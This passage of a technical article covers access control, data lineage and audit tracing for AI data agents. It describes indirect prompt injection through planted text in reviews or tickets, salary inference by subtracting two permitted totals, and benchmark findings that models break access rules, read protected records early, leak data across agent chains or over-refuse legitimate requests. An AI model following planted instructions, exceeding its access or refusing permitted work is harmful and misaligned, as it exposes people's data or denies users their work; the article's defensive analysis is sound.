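SELECT SUM(amount - refunded) FROM orders
WHERE product_id = 417
  AND order_date >= '2026-08-01' AND order_date < '2026-11-01'
  AND country = 'DE';   -- the warehouse adds this line
```

A column mask hides or replaces the values in a column, which can change a total without causing an error. If the company shows zeros in the `refunded` column to anyone outside finance, a marketing analyst who is allowed to see all countries gets revenue of $3.8 million instead of $3.5 million. Showing empty values would be safer, because the sum would also be empty and the agent could notice. Fei and Yang (2026) also warn in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* that masking can silently suppress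 results in ways that are hard to debug.

A company can put access rules in several places, with different results.

| Where the rule is | What it can restrict | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Tables, rows and columns, in every query | Everything the shared login can read, if people share one |
| Semantic layer | The metrics and dimensions each person may use | Queries sent directly to the tables |
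| MCP server | The tools an agent may call, and whether it may change data | Forbidden rows and columns, unless the server also inspects queries |
| Prompt | Nothing | Any request that the model misjudges |

Row filters and column masks belong in the database because every query ends up there. The authorization system sets when a token expires, and the MCP server and database must reject the token after that. Least privilege applies everywhere it can be enforced: the database account should have few permissions, the semantic layer should offer only suitable metrics, and the MCP server should expose only the necessary tools.

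### What happens when access is missing

When a user lacks access to a table, OpenAI's agent either reports this or falls back to other datasets that the user is allowed to read. The fallback lets people keep working, but it probably means that two people can get different answers to the same question, which Xu and colleagues don't discuss.

Suppose only finance and the sales director may read `orders`, and a marketing analyst's agent falls back to a summary table that ignores returns. The director gets $3.5 million for Product X and the analyst gets $3.8 million. Row filters also give users different totals. If the German manager can see only Germany's rows, a reply of "$0.6 million" looks like a company total unless it mentions Germany.

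OpenAI's agent summarizes its assumptions and links to the query results, so a careful reader could discover the substitution. Putting the limitation next to the figure, as in "$0.6 million, Germany only", would be better. An agent about to act on a figure should usually stop instead of using a substitute.

Reusing saved answers can cause the opposite problem, such as giving the manager a total that an agent computed for the director. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes storing each result with a record of the columns used to compute it. The system would return a saved result to another department only if that department may see every sensitive column used. This protection fails if the record omits a column.

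In Meta's *agentic solution for warehouse data access* (2025), when someone reaches a restricted table, a data-user agent suggests less restricted tables, rewrites the query to avoid restricted columns, arranges a limited preview or drafts an access request. A separate data-owner agent assesses requests using the owner's written procedures.

For a preview, the agents consider the employee's recent work. For example, someone woken by an alert at midnight to repair a data pipeline probably needs that pipeline's data. The agents also check whether the query totals the data or takes a random sample. Each employee has a daily data budget based on their normal use. A language model proposes a decision, and fixed rules then check its risk. Meta tests the system every day on past requests, but its account includes no accuracy figures.

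In 2025 a person still oversaw the requests. Mangtani and colleagues report that by June 2026 the system could approve some automatically where policy allowed. Meta wants to cut the wait from hours or days to seconds or minutes, partly because people bypass a control when a workaround is faster.

Meta also checks policy at each query or tool call, and can allow the request, return only aggregated data, remove sensitive parts or deny the request. The decision depends partly on the agent's identity and environment, so an administrator's agent doesn't automatically get the administrator's full access. For sensitive work, the agent sends its prompt into a closed environment and receives a reference to a checked result without seeing the raw data. Programs inside the closed environment can explore widely because it controls what leaves.

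### Whether models follow access rules

An instruction such as "never show salaries to anyone outside HR" makes a model less likely to reveal a salary but can't guarantee that it won't. If the agent's login can read the `salary` column, the database will return salaries whenever the model queries that column. A database permission applies regardless of what query the model writes.

Fei and Yang measured how often models break access rules given in the prompt. They combined questions from three public test sets with invented job roles to produce 21,502 cases. Each prompt listed what the role could access, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows how often three of the models broke the rules.

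| Question set | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snowflake-R1-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.6% | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| BIRD | 10.5% | 7.7% | 65.1% |
| LiveSQLBench | 17.8% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

Snowflake's small model did about as badly on the first two sets as a model that never refused. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

These rates overstate the danger of leaks. They include cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query using only permitted columns, which gives a wrong answer without exposing anything. GPT-5-mini broke the rules in 12.7% of BIRD cases, but it tried to read forbidden columns in only about a third of those.

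Removing the forbidden columns from the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's violation rate to 26.8%. Its attempts to read forbidden columns roughly doubled because it guessed their names. Training a different small model to refuse cut its violations on Spider from 50% to 6%, but the model then wrongly refused in 20% of all cases.

A second model can check the first one's query. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini caught 95% of forbidden BIRD requests with this check, up from 76% without it. However, more than a fifth of the refusals were mistaken, and longer policies made every method less reliable. Both research teams used an ordinary program to work out which requests were forbidden, and a company can use the same kind of program to enforce the rules.

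Some permissions depend on facts in the company's records. For example, an agent paying an invoice to a new recipient may be allowed to open the confidential bank details only after confirming that someone has verified the recipient. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 100 such tasks, each in a permitted and a forbidden version. An agent passed a task only if it completed the permitted version and did no harm in the forbidden one.

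GPT 6.2 Astra did best of the 11 model configurations, passing 59.8% of the pairs, a statistical tie with Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. Astra explicitly refused 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Neon read protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden cases, though it always then refused the forbidden action. Across all the models, these early reads made up 78.3% of violations in the forbidden cases, and a company that reviewed only its agents' final decisions would miss them.

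Zhao and Lin chose the tasks partly by how models performed on them, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary work. In a separate set of tasks, fixed in advance, they gave four models a checklist of the conditions to confirm. On the 12 tasks with protected records, success rates rose from 31–86% to 97–100%.

Good instructions can therefore prevent many mistakes. But there were only 12 tasks, the records contained no planted instructions, and somebody had to know which conditions mattered. A company that can write such a checklist can often turn it into code. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgment as one layer of defense alongside technical enforcement.

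### When two permitted totals reveal a salary

Allowed queries can also reveal data that database permissions are meant to hide. Suppose a manager may not see individual salaries but may see salary totals for groups of at least ten people. The Berlin office has 12 employees, one of whom joined in October. If no other staff or salaries changed, an agent acting for the manager can subtract September's total from October's to get the new employee's salary.

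```sql
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM employees
WHERE office = 'Berlin';             -- 12 people: $960,000

SELECT SUM(salary) FROM employees
WHERE office = 'Berlin'
  AND start_date < '2026-10-01';     -- 11 people: $865,000
```

Both groups are large enough, but the difference between the totals is the new employee's pay, $960,000 − $865,000 = $95,000. Delegated access doesn't help, because the manager is allowed to run both queries.

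*SAFENLIDB* (2025) and other papers describe this risk in systems that query databases for people. Fei and Yang exclude it from their test. They give the example of someone who isn't allowed to see salaries but can calculate them from hourly wages and hours worked.

Agents make accidental disclosure more likely because they explore by adding and removing filters. An agent asked why Berlin's payroll rose might well run both queries and include both totals in its explanation, even if nobody was trying to learn a salary. Ten queries form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Most pairs reveal nothing, but a rule that checks one query at a time will miss the ones that do.

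*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) credits Denning and colleagues with pointing out in 1979 that a series of allowed queries can isolate one person's record. A stricter database therefore compares each query with earlier ones and refuses it if together they single out too few people. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) notes that tracking past queries takes a lot of computation and that two people can get around the check by pooling their answers. If everyone uses one service account, the database can't keep a separate query history for each person.

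The system can also add random error to its answers. If each payroll total could be off by up to $10,000 either way, the two totals would show only that the new employee's salary is between $75,000 and $115,000. But if the error changed each time, an agent could repeat a query and average the errors away, so the system would have to limit repetitions or give the same inexact answer every time.

The error also has to be fairly large. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) summarizes Dinur and Nissim's result that someone with enough random totals can reconstruct almost an entire database of *n* records unless the answers are off by at least roughly √*n*. For a database of 10,000 employees, that means errors of about 100.

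Finance can't use payroll totals with random errors. To keep the totals exact, a company can limit the available breakdowns instead. For example, its semantic layer could offer payroll by office and quarter but not by start date. If one person joins an office between two quarters and nothing else changes, comparing the two quarters' totals still reveals that person's salary. Meta's data budget is a weak defense here because two small queries would easily fit within it.

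### Instructions hidden in data

Data can also misdirect an agent. A language model receives its instructions, the user's question and the retrieved data as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data the agent retrieves. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) explains that anyone who can write a ticket comment, a chat message or a document can do this. A data warehouse also holds plenty of text from outsiders, such as product reviews and delivery notes.

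An agent summarizing complaints about Product X might read one that tells it to collect other customers' addresses and email them to a stranger. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran cite the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Without email or any other outside connection, the agent could still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't send the addresses out.

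Delegated access limits the damage to what the person asking can see and do. That could still be a lot, since the German manager may be allowed both to read German customers' addresses and to send email.

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran propose that an agent may use retrieved text to suggest an action but never to authorize one. An agent handling a refund can read the customer's complaint and suggest an amount, but rules that a person has already extracted from the refund policy and stored in code determine whether it may pay. The software applies those rules by checking live data to confirm that the customer has paid, hasn't already received a refund, and is asking for no more than the agent's user may approve. If no rule covers the case, the agent passes it to a person.

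A planted sentence such as "the manager has approved this refund" then has no authority. It can still influence what the agent proposes, and a human approver might believe fabricated evidence. Each stored rule links to the passage it came from, so a policy change can prompt a review, but a person has to decide whether the rule is still right.

### Agents with nobody present

Suppose an agent emails Product X's revenue to 30 people every Monday at 06:00. Nobody requests the report each time, so it isn't obvious whose permissions the agent should use. If it uses those of the employee who set it up, the report may fail when that employee leaves. The report may also show recipients data that only the employee could see.

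A service account is reasonable here if it has a named owner and can read only the tables the report needs. The account's permissions don't determine who may read the result, so the company should either limit the report to what all 30 recipients may see or produce separate versions.

Extra permissions are harder to approve at that hour. Under the MCP rules, an agent acting for a user should normally request a missing permission, while one acting on its own behalf may stop. Stopping is usually safer for an unattended report.

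Long tasks also weaken the protection that short-lived tokens provide, because an agent can use a refresh token to obtain new access tokens without asking the person again. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's July 2026 revision clarifies how agents request refresh tokens and has them keep earlier permissions when they ask for more. This avoids interruptions, but an agent that can renew a five-minute token for months effectively has permanent access, and its permissions tend to accumulate. The company therefore needs a way to revoke them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats revocation as a separate part of managing delegated authority.

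### Agents that call other agents

An agent that needs payroll data might ask a specialist payroll agent for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the first agent may pass on only part of the request, and the second may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. This recreates the service account problem, even if the user logged in properly at the start.

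Giving every agent in the chain the person's full authority violates least privilege, as *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out, but an agent with only its own permissions may be unable to finish the job. Existing standards partly help by letting a server exchange one token for another that records the chain of agents acting for a person. However, *Bounded Agents* (2026) cautions that recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority at each step.

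*EAIR* (2026) tested what happens when the user's permissions aren't passed along with the request. The setup was deliberately vulnerable, with a specialist agent told to trust its internal colleague and a tool that didn't restrict any fields. In 70 of 90 runs across ten models, restricted information reached someone not allowed to see it. That count relies on a judge's assessment of the replies. A search for exact planted values found leaks in only 32 runs.

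The specialist agents could ask about authorization in every run, but they did so in only six and never asked who the requester was or what that person was allowed to see.

Several recent proposals would keep the original person's identity throughout the chain, reduce permissions at each step and tie them to a particular task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this approach as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Mangtani and colleagues list combining policies across agents as one of Meta's unsolved problems. Until better methods exist, a payroll agent should probably not rely on another agent's assurance that a request is allowed, and the payroll database should check the original person's permissions itself.

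## Tracing a figure back to its source data

An agent can have the right permissions, use a table loaded that morning and still give a wrong total. Suppose it tells the sales director that Product X brought in $3.4 million in the fiscal third quarter, while finance's total is $3.5 million. An analyst or another agent can follow the data lineage back from the agent's figure to find the missing $0.1 million.

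### From the wrong figure back to its cause

| Step back | What is there | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The SQL that the agent ran | The right product and the right dates |
| Metric definition | `SUM(orders.amount - orders.refunded)` | The approved formula |
| Table | `orders` | Amounts of $3.8 million, as expected, but refunds of $0.4 million instead of $0.3 million |
| Job | `build_orders`, which adds up each order's refunds | Correct code and a successful run |
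| Source system | The payment processor's refund file | The processor sent October's file twice, and the company loaded both copies |

Because the order amounts in the table are right, the analyst can ignore the web shop's data and trace only the refunds.

Nothing in this chain raised an error. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), which tests how well agents diagnose faulty data pipelines, describes a similar case. A dashboard showed daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an exchange-rate table was supplying the previous day's rates. The error passed through a payments table and a revenue table before reaching the dashboard, and no test failed.

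### From the faulty source to everything it reached

Once the analyst has found the duplicate file, the company needs to know what else it affected. Following the links forward gives a tree:

```text
refund file
└─ raw_refunds
   ├─ orders
   │  ├─ net_revenue ──── director's answer, Monday report
   │  └─ gross_revenue ── demand dashboard
   └─ refund_rates ────── agent that approves refunds
```

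Table-level lineage makes the demand dashboard suspect because the dashboard reads `orders`. Column-level lineage shows that `gross_revenue` uses only `orders.amount`, which comes from the web shop, so the dashboard is probably fine.

The agent that approves refunds is the most urgent case. It may have turned down customers whose doubled refunds made them look like habitual returners. Repairing the table won't reverse those decisions. Lineage shows that the agent reads `refund_rates`, but finding the customers it wrongly refused also requires a record of the agent's steps.

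### Reading the SQL

Software can work out much of this tree by reading the SQL that builds each table. Here is the query inside `build_orders`:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders AS
SELECT o.order_id, o.product_id, o.order_date, o.amount,
       COALESCE(r.refunded, 0) AS refunded
FROM raw_orders AS o
LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
           FROM raw_refunds
           GROUP BY order_id) AS r
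  ON r.order_id = o.order_id;
```

A parser breaks the query into a tree of its parts and traces each output column back to its inputs. If `amount` means an order's price in one place and a refund in another, the parser has to distinguish the two to trace `orders.refunded` to `raw_refunds.amount`. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) presents an open-source library that works this way, and argues that existing tools either add overhead by hooking into query execution or don't trace columns accurately enough.

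Kwok and colleagues tested the accuracy of another parser, sqlglot, by changing one source column at a time, rerunning the pipeline's SQL and recording which output columns changed. Across 13 projects, sqlglot found 904 of 958 dependencies between columns and reported no false ones.

That count leaves out another 225 cases in which a column affected a total only because the query joined or grouped by it. The parser's column lineage excludes these cases by design. If they count as misses, the parser found about 76% of all the dependencies. The order number in `build_orders` is such a column. If the processor mixed up its order numbers, refunds would be assigned to the wrong products, but the column lineage of `refunded` would still lead only to `raw_refunds.amount`.

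The demand dashboard is safe because the job reduces the refunds to one row per order before the join, so the duplicate file could not inflate gross revenue through fan-out. Column lineage doesn't show that reduction. A company can use column lineage to decide where to look first, but should start from table lineage when deciding which figures to withdraw.

### Events from running jobs

A job can also report what it read and wrote. OpenLineage is an open standard for such reports. According to OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility*, an event identifies the job, the particular run, its inputs and its outputs, and can carry extra pieces of metadata called facets. A simplified event for `build_orders` would look like this:

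```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-11-01T02:14:00Z",
  "job":     {"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "build_orders"},
  "run":     {"runId": "d46e465b-d358-4d32-83d4-df660ff614dd"},
  "inputs":  [{"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "raw_orders"},
              {"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "raw_refunds"}],
  "outputs": [{"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "orders"}]
}
```

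Other events mark the start or failure of a run. Parsing SQL shows what a job would read, while an event shows that a particular run took place, when it ran and whether it finished.

Le Dem, who leads OpenLineage, argues in *Extending OpenLineage with Facets* that companies need a shared standard because they process data with SQL warehouses, Spark, Pandas and machine-learning tools, and no single vendor can trace it through all of them. With a shared standard, other products can collect the lineage events. Google Cloud's *OpenLineage mapping* explains how its lineage service stores them, including column links from its Spark service.

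A plain list of a job's inputs and outputs can imply links that don't exist. Suppose one job builds `orders` from two files and `shipments` from a third, the parcel file. Connecting every input to every output gives six links, of which only three are real, and a fault in the parcel file would appear to affect revenue figures calculated from `orders`. A newer OpenLineage facet lists the actual links, and programs that receive it should not infer any others.

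### What both methods miss

| Gap | Example | From reading SQL | From job events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code outside SQL | A Python script removes suspicious refunds | Nothing | The tables it used, if someone set the script up to send events |
| Manual edits | An employee types a correction into `orders` | At most the edit itself, with no source | Nothing |
| Copied files | An analyst downloads `orders`, changes it in a spreadsheet and uploads it as a new table | Nothing before the upload | Nothing before the upload |

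Language models may help trace data through a Python script. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, a 2025 benchmark, tests them on pipelines that mix several programming languages. But no parser can recover what happened in a spreadsheet. A table with no recorded source could be original data or an undocumented copy, so an agent shouldn't treat an empty lineage as evidence that the data is original.

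### Which rows a result depends on

Table and column lineage covers every row at once, but only some of October's refund rows are bad. Database researchers have developed ways to trace single rows. In this small example, a letter labels each row:

| Label | Table | Row |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | `orders` | Order 1, product 417, Germany |
| *b* | `orders` | Order 2, product 417, Germany |
| *c* | `orders` | Order 3, product 417, France |
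| *p* | `products` | Product 417 is called Product X |

An agent asks in which countries Product X has sold:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT o.country
FROM orders AS o
JOIN products AS p ON o.product_id = p.product_id
WHERE p.name = 'Product X';
```

The query returns Germany and France.

| Result | Why-provenance | Where-provenance | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | *a* with *p*, or *b* with *p* | The `country` column in *a* and *b* | *ap* + *bp* |
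| France | *c* with *p* | The `country` column in *c* | *cp* |

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced the distinction between why-provenance and where-provenance, shown in the middle columns. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, while where-provenance is the location from which the database copied the value. Row *p* is part of the why-provenance of both countries because without it no order would count as a sale of Product X. It isn't in their where-provenance, since neither country's name came from the `products` table.

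*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced these polynomials. Each one multiplies the letters of rows that the query uses together and adds the alternative ways of reaching the same result. Setting a bad row's letter to 0 and the others to 1 shows whether a result survives that row's removal. If *b* is bad, Germany's polynomial becomes 1·1 + 0·1 = 1, so Germany stays in the answer because of order 1. If *c* is bad, France's becomes 0 and France drops out. If *p* is bad, both countries drop out.

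A list of contributing rows isn't enough to determine whether a result still holds when one of those rows turns out to be bad. Green and colleagues give an example in which two results both depend on rows *r* and *s*, but their polynomials are 2*s*² + *rs* and 2*r*² + *rs*. If *r* is bad, setting it to 0 reduces the polynomials to 2*s*² and 0, so only the first result survives.

Why-provenance keeps the alternatives separate and can also answer that question, but it doesn't count them. Suppose a loading error adds a second row for Product X, labeled *q*. Germany's polynomial is then (*a* + *b*)(*p* + *q*), which has four terms instead of two. The query still returns the same list of countries, but the extra terms reveal the duplicate row, which would double a revenue total.

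Polynomials can also determine who may see a result. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes a rule that takes the strictest classification among rows used together and the least strict among alternatives. If *a* is secret, *b* is confidential and *p* is public, then someone with confidential clearance may learn that Product X has sold in Germany, because *b* and *p* are enough to show it.

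### Tracing a total

Sums such as revenue need an extension of this method. Removing different rows gives different totals, and a polynomial for each possible total would soon become unmanageable, since even 20 orders have more than a million combinations of rows to keep or remove.

Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach a label to each value inside the sum. In their example, a department has salaries of 20, 10 and 15, and its total is

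$$p_1 \otimes 20 + p_2 \otimes 10 + p_3 \otimes 15$$

The symbol ⊗ keeps each salary tied to the row it came from. With every label set to 1, the total is 45. If the third row is bad, setting *p*₃ to 0 gives 30. Similarly, setting the labels of the duplicate refunds to 0 would change Product X's revenue from $3.4 million to $3.5 million without another query. Removing a row nearly always changes a sum, so it is more useful to ask how much the sum changes than whether it does.

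Some common calculations remain difficult to trace. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which applies provenance to rules for how agents use data, notes that polynomials have no universally accepted form for differences between tables, recursion or windowing. These operations answer questions such as which products no customer has returned, which products contain a part at any depth, and how revenue has accumulated over the year.

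Row-level tracing also takes a lot of computing resources. One method is to rewrite each query so that it returns the polynomials along with the answer, and *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes a way to do this that isn't tied to one database product. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) compares eager methods like this one, which slow the query and take up storage, with lazy methods, which work out the provenance only when someone asks. Lazy methods need no extra processing or storage in advance, but they fail if the source data is no longer available.

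They also show that two queries with identical results can have different provenance. For example, the agent could take the product number from `orders` or `products`. The number would be the same, but its where-provenance would differ. Tracing an answer later therefore requires the exact query as well as the data.

### Reproducing an agent's past answer

Suppose an auditor asks in March why the agent told the director $3.4 million in November. By then the company has removed the duplicate refunds. Finance has also changed the definition of net revenue to subtract discounts, which came to $0.2 million for the quarter. If the auditor has only some of November's records, the result changes:

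| Data | Definition | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | November | November | $3.4 million |
| March | November | November | $3.5 million |
| November | March | November | $3.2 million |
| November | November | A new one, for the calendar quarter | $3.0 million |

Reproducing the answer requires the data snapshot, the definition version and the query text together. November's query returns $3.3 million when run on March's data with March's definition. That happens to equal calendar-quarter sales before returns, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent had confused the two quarters.

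The query text should be the SQL that the warehouse ran, because asking the director's question again could produce a different query. This SQL contains the formula, but the definition version is still needed to show whether finance had approved that formula in November. If the company stored only the agent's short request to the semantic layer, the version is also needed to recover the formula itself.

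OpenLineage's early planning document, *Open lineage initiative*, lists items to attach to jobs and datasets, including the data version, source code version, parameters and logical time. Logical time is the date that a run treats as the present. Without it, rerunning a query for "last quarter" at a later date could return a different quarter's data.

Snapshots are the hardest part to keep. Many warehouses let users query a table as it was at an earlier time, but they usually delete old versions after a set period. A company could keep full snapshots only for figures that go to its board, its regulators or an agent that acts on them, and store the query and its result for everything else. For those other figures, it could later show what the agent reported, but it couldn't always explain why the agent reported it.

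### Checking lineage before answering

An agent can also use lineage to avoid giving a wrong answer in the first place. Before it runs the Product X query, it could:

1. list the tables in the query;
2. follow their lineage back to the jobs that feed them;
3. look up each job's latest run;
4. if a run failed or never happened, use another approved table or state the limitation in its reply.

Tracing lineage catches a fault that a freshness check on `orders` alone would miss. Suppose the job that loads October's refunds fails, but `build_orders` runs on time with the refunds it already has. The `orders` table then looks fresh, and the agent reports $3.6 million. Lineage links `orders` to the failed job. Tracing it would not have caught the duplicate refund file, because every job in that case succeeded.

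OpenAI's data agent receives table lineage and can query the pipeline scheduler, which gives it most of what it needs to check for failed jobs. Xu and colleagues don't say whether it runs this check before every answer.

The closest measurements to tracing a figure are of how well agents diagnose faults. Kwok and colleagues planted faults in working pipelines and asked agents to find the cause. Seven models identified it in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, a model had inspected less than half of the evidence on the path to the fault in 18% of its correct diagnoses. All of these poorly supported diagnoses came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message that named the broken column, and none came from cases where a figure was silently wrong.

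Causes further upstream of the symptom were harder to find. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 found 88% of causes one step upstream but 67% of those three steps upstream, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 38% to 6%. Agents also tended to recognize the type of fault without finding its location. When the fault was missing values, they named the type 93% of the time and the right location only 6% of the time.

None of this shows that access to lineage makes agents more accurate. GPT-5-mini found the cause in 7 of 20 attempts with a lineage tool and 10 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the tool, it wrote its own SQL and sampled rows. A simple program that followed lineage without a language model located at most 11% of the faults. Lineage narrows the search to upstream tables, but an agent or a person still has to judge which one is wrong.

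Lineage may make an agent's search cheaper. Agents with the full set of tools, including lineage, cost about a third less to run than agents limited to database tools, at similar accuracy. The two groups also differed in other tools, so lineage may not explain the whole saving.

Telling agents to use existing user reports had a larger effect. In one project, the reports described the symptoms and often contained clues to the cause, but GPT-5-mini never opened them. When the instructions mentioned the reports and required the agent to trace problems upstream, it read them every time, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. The tracing requirement may also have contributed to the gain.

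### An older demand for traceable figures

Bank supervisors asked for traceable figures long before AI agents began querying data. In the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with principles known as BCBS 239, which require banks to combine their risk data completely, accurately and on time. A bank can hardly show that it does this without tracing its totals back through its systems.

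Large banks have found it very difficult to comply with BCBS 239. Risk.net's *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* reports that only three of the most important global banks fully complied at the end of 2017. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* found that none did a year later. In the 2022 assessment, two of 31 banks fully complied, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The Basel Committee's 2023 progress report noted that most banks still had significant work to do seven years after the expected date of compliance.

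A bank that falls short on a single principle is not fully compliant, so the figures don't mean that 29 banks were unable to trace their totals. Forvis Mazars (2024), an accounting firm, reports that average ratings for the timeliness, accuracy and clarity of risk reports fell between 2019 and 2022, even though more banks fully met the principle on data architecture and IT systems.

These banks were under pressure from their supervisors and had far larger budgets than most companies. A company that wants to trace its agents' figures would do better to start with the few figures the agents act on than to try to map all its data.

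## Recording what an agent read and did

To find the customers its refund agent wrongly turned down, the company needs both data lineage and a record linking each of the agent's decisions to the data the agent had read.

### What a database log leaves out

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran add an audit to their letter-of-credit scenario. Six months after the bank's agent approved the $2.4 million, a regulator asks why. The bank's database log might contain these lines:

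```text
14:32:07  trade_agent  SELECT kyc_status FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 8812
14:32:11  trade_agent  SELECT kyc_status FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 8821
14:32:34  trade_agent  UPDATE letters_of_credit SET status = 'approved' WHERE id = 'LC-4892'
```

The `kyc_status` column shows whether the bank has verified a customer's identity. KYC stands for "know your customer".

The database log records which queries ran, when, and under which login, but not what the two lookups returned or which of them led to the approval. The agent may have swapped two digits and tried again, or another session under the same login may have been handling a different customer. The agent also checked a sanctions list through an outside service, so that step isn't in the log.

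A trace keeps those results. It records each step of a task as a span, with a start time, an end time and usually a link to the step that began it. The trace in the bank scenario has four spans:

```text
Letter of credit LC-4892                      14:32:04 to 14:32:34
├─ Identity check    compliance database      verified
├─ Sanctions check   outside service          clear
├─ Credit terms      policy engine            within limits
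└─ Decision                                   APPROVE, 94% confidence
```

Suppose an agent approves a letter of credit for customer 8812, but the trace shows that it checked the identity of customer 8821. An auditor could establish from the trace, but not from the database log, that the agent verified the wrong customer.

Engineers developed spans to follow one request through many servers. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording spans, now covers agents too. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise companies to trace an agent from its first day in use, because adding tracing to a running system is hard. If the agent's software also writes the trace's number into each query as a comment, the company can match those queries in the database log to the trace.

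Sadalage and Chandrasekaran overstate what the trace shows, though. They write that it would show the regulator that the agent "approved because all three passed", but the spans show only that three checks passed and that an approval followed. An agent that approved every application would leave the same trace for this one. They also want the bank to be able to explain why the agent overlooked a minor discrepancy in the documents, but none of the four spans covers a document check.

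### Entities, activities and agents

A list of spans shows the order of the steps, but not always which step used which result. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes those connections as a graph with three kinds of item. An entity is a piece of data, such as the "clear" result. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as the sanctions check. An agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so the term covers people, organizations and ordinary programs as well as AI agents.

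Part of the bank's trace would look like this:

```text
sanctions_check   used                customer_8812
clear_result      wasGeneratedBy      sanctions_check
approval_step     used                clear_result
approval          wasGeneratedBy      approval_step
approval_step     wasAssociatedWith   trade_agent
trade_agent       actedOnBehalfOf     loan_officer
```

As with data lineage, the bank can follow the links back from `approval` to the customer record, or forward from a faulty record to every decision that used it. The last line connects the agent to the employee it was serving.

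The standard predates today's agents and has no specific place for a prompt or a call to a language model. Many programs that run agents do record these, but separately from the rest of the company's data processing. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, put everything in one graph by adding these items:

| Added item | Kind in W3C PROV | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Agent | The trade-finance agent |
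| Tool run | Activity | The sanctions check |
| Model call | Activity | One request to the language model |
| Prompt | Entity | The instructions and data in that request |
| Response | Entity | The text that the model returned |
| Model | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |

A `wasInformedBy` link connects a tool run to the model calls that informed it. To capture this, a programmer adds one line above each tool's code, which makes the software save the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response. The 2025 version recorded an agent's name and number but not the version of its tools, so an auditor couldn't see whether a tool's code had changed between two decisions.

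### A demonstration with a 3D printer

Souza and colleagues designed their demonstration around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds an object in up to thousands of layers. After each layer, sensor readings go to a physics model, which predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer. Another program scores the options, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. The agent takes its earlier decisions into account, so a bad choice can affect every later layer.

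The researchers give five questions that the graph can answer:

- Which data, back to the first sensor reading, lay behind a decision?
- Which options and scores did the agent have at layer 2, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision affect?
- Where did an error start, and how far did it spread?

The demonstration shows that such a graph is feasible, but the researchers didn't measure whether it makes an agent more reliable or helps people find faults faster. They call the evaluation preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the physics model was unfinished, so they ran their questions on a workflow that imitated the planned one.

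Tracing a fault forward through the graph can also flag steps that the fault didn't change. Each decision is an input to the next, so a fault at layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print would flag all 998 later layers. The graph records that a later step had the faulty decision as an input, but not whether that decision made a difference.

### What influenced a decision and what supports it

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, bases its framework on the distinction between influence and support. An item influences an action if the agent would have acted differently without the item, and supports it if the item's content justifies the action.

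Suppose the bank's agent has a false note in its memory that the legal department has already cleared this customer's documents. The note makes the agent ignore the discrepancy and approve the letter of credit. A false memory can cause an action in this way without being evidence for it. Sometimes an agent also has information that supports its action but played no part in causing it.

| Item | Did it influence the approval? | Does it support the approval? |
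|---|---|---|
| The false note about the documents | Yes | No |
| The "clear" sanctions result | No, if the agent would have approved without it | Yes |
| A genuine document review that the agent never opened | No | Yes |

A log can show that the note was in the prompt, but not what would have happened without it. To find that out, the bank has to remove the note and run the decision again. During these replays, it should give the agent the saved tool results to keep everything else the same and prevent the replay from approving another $2.4 million.

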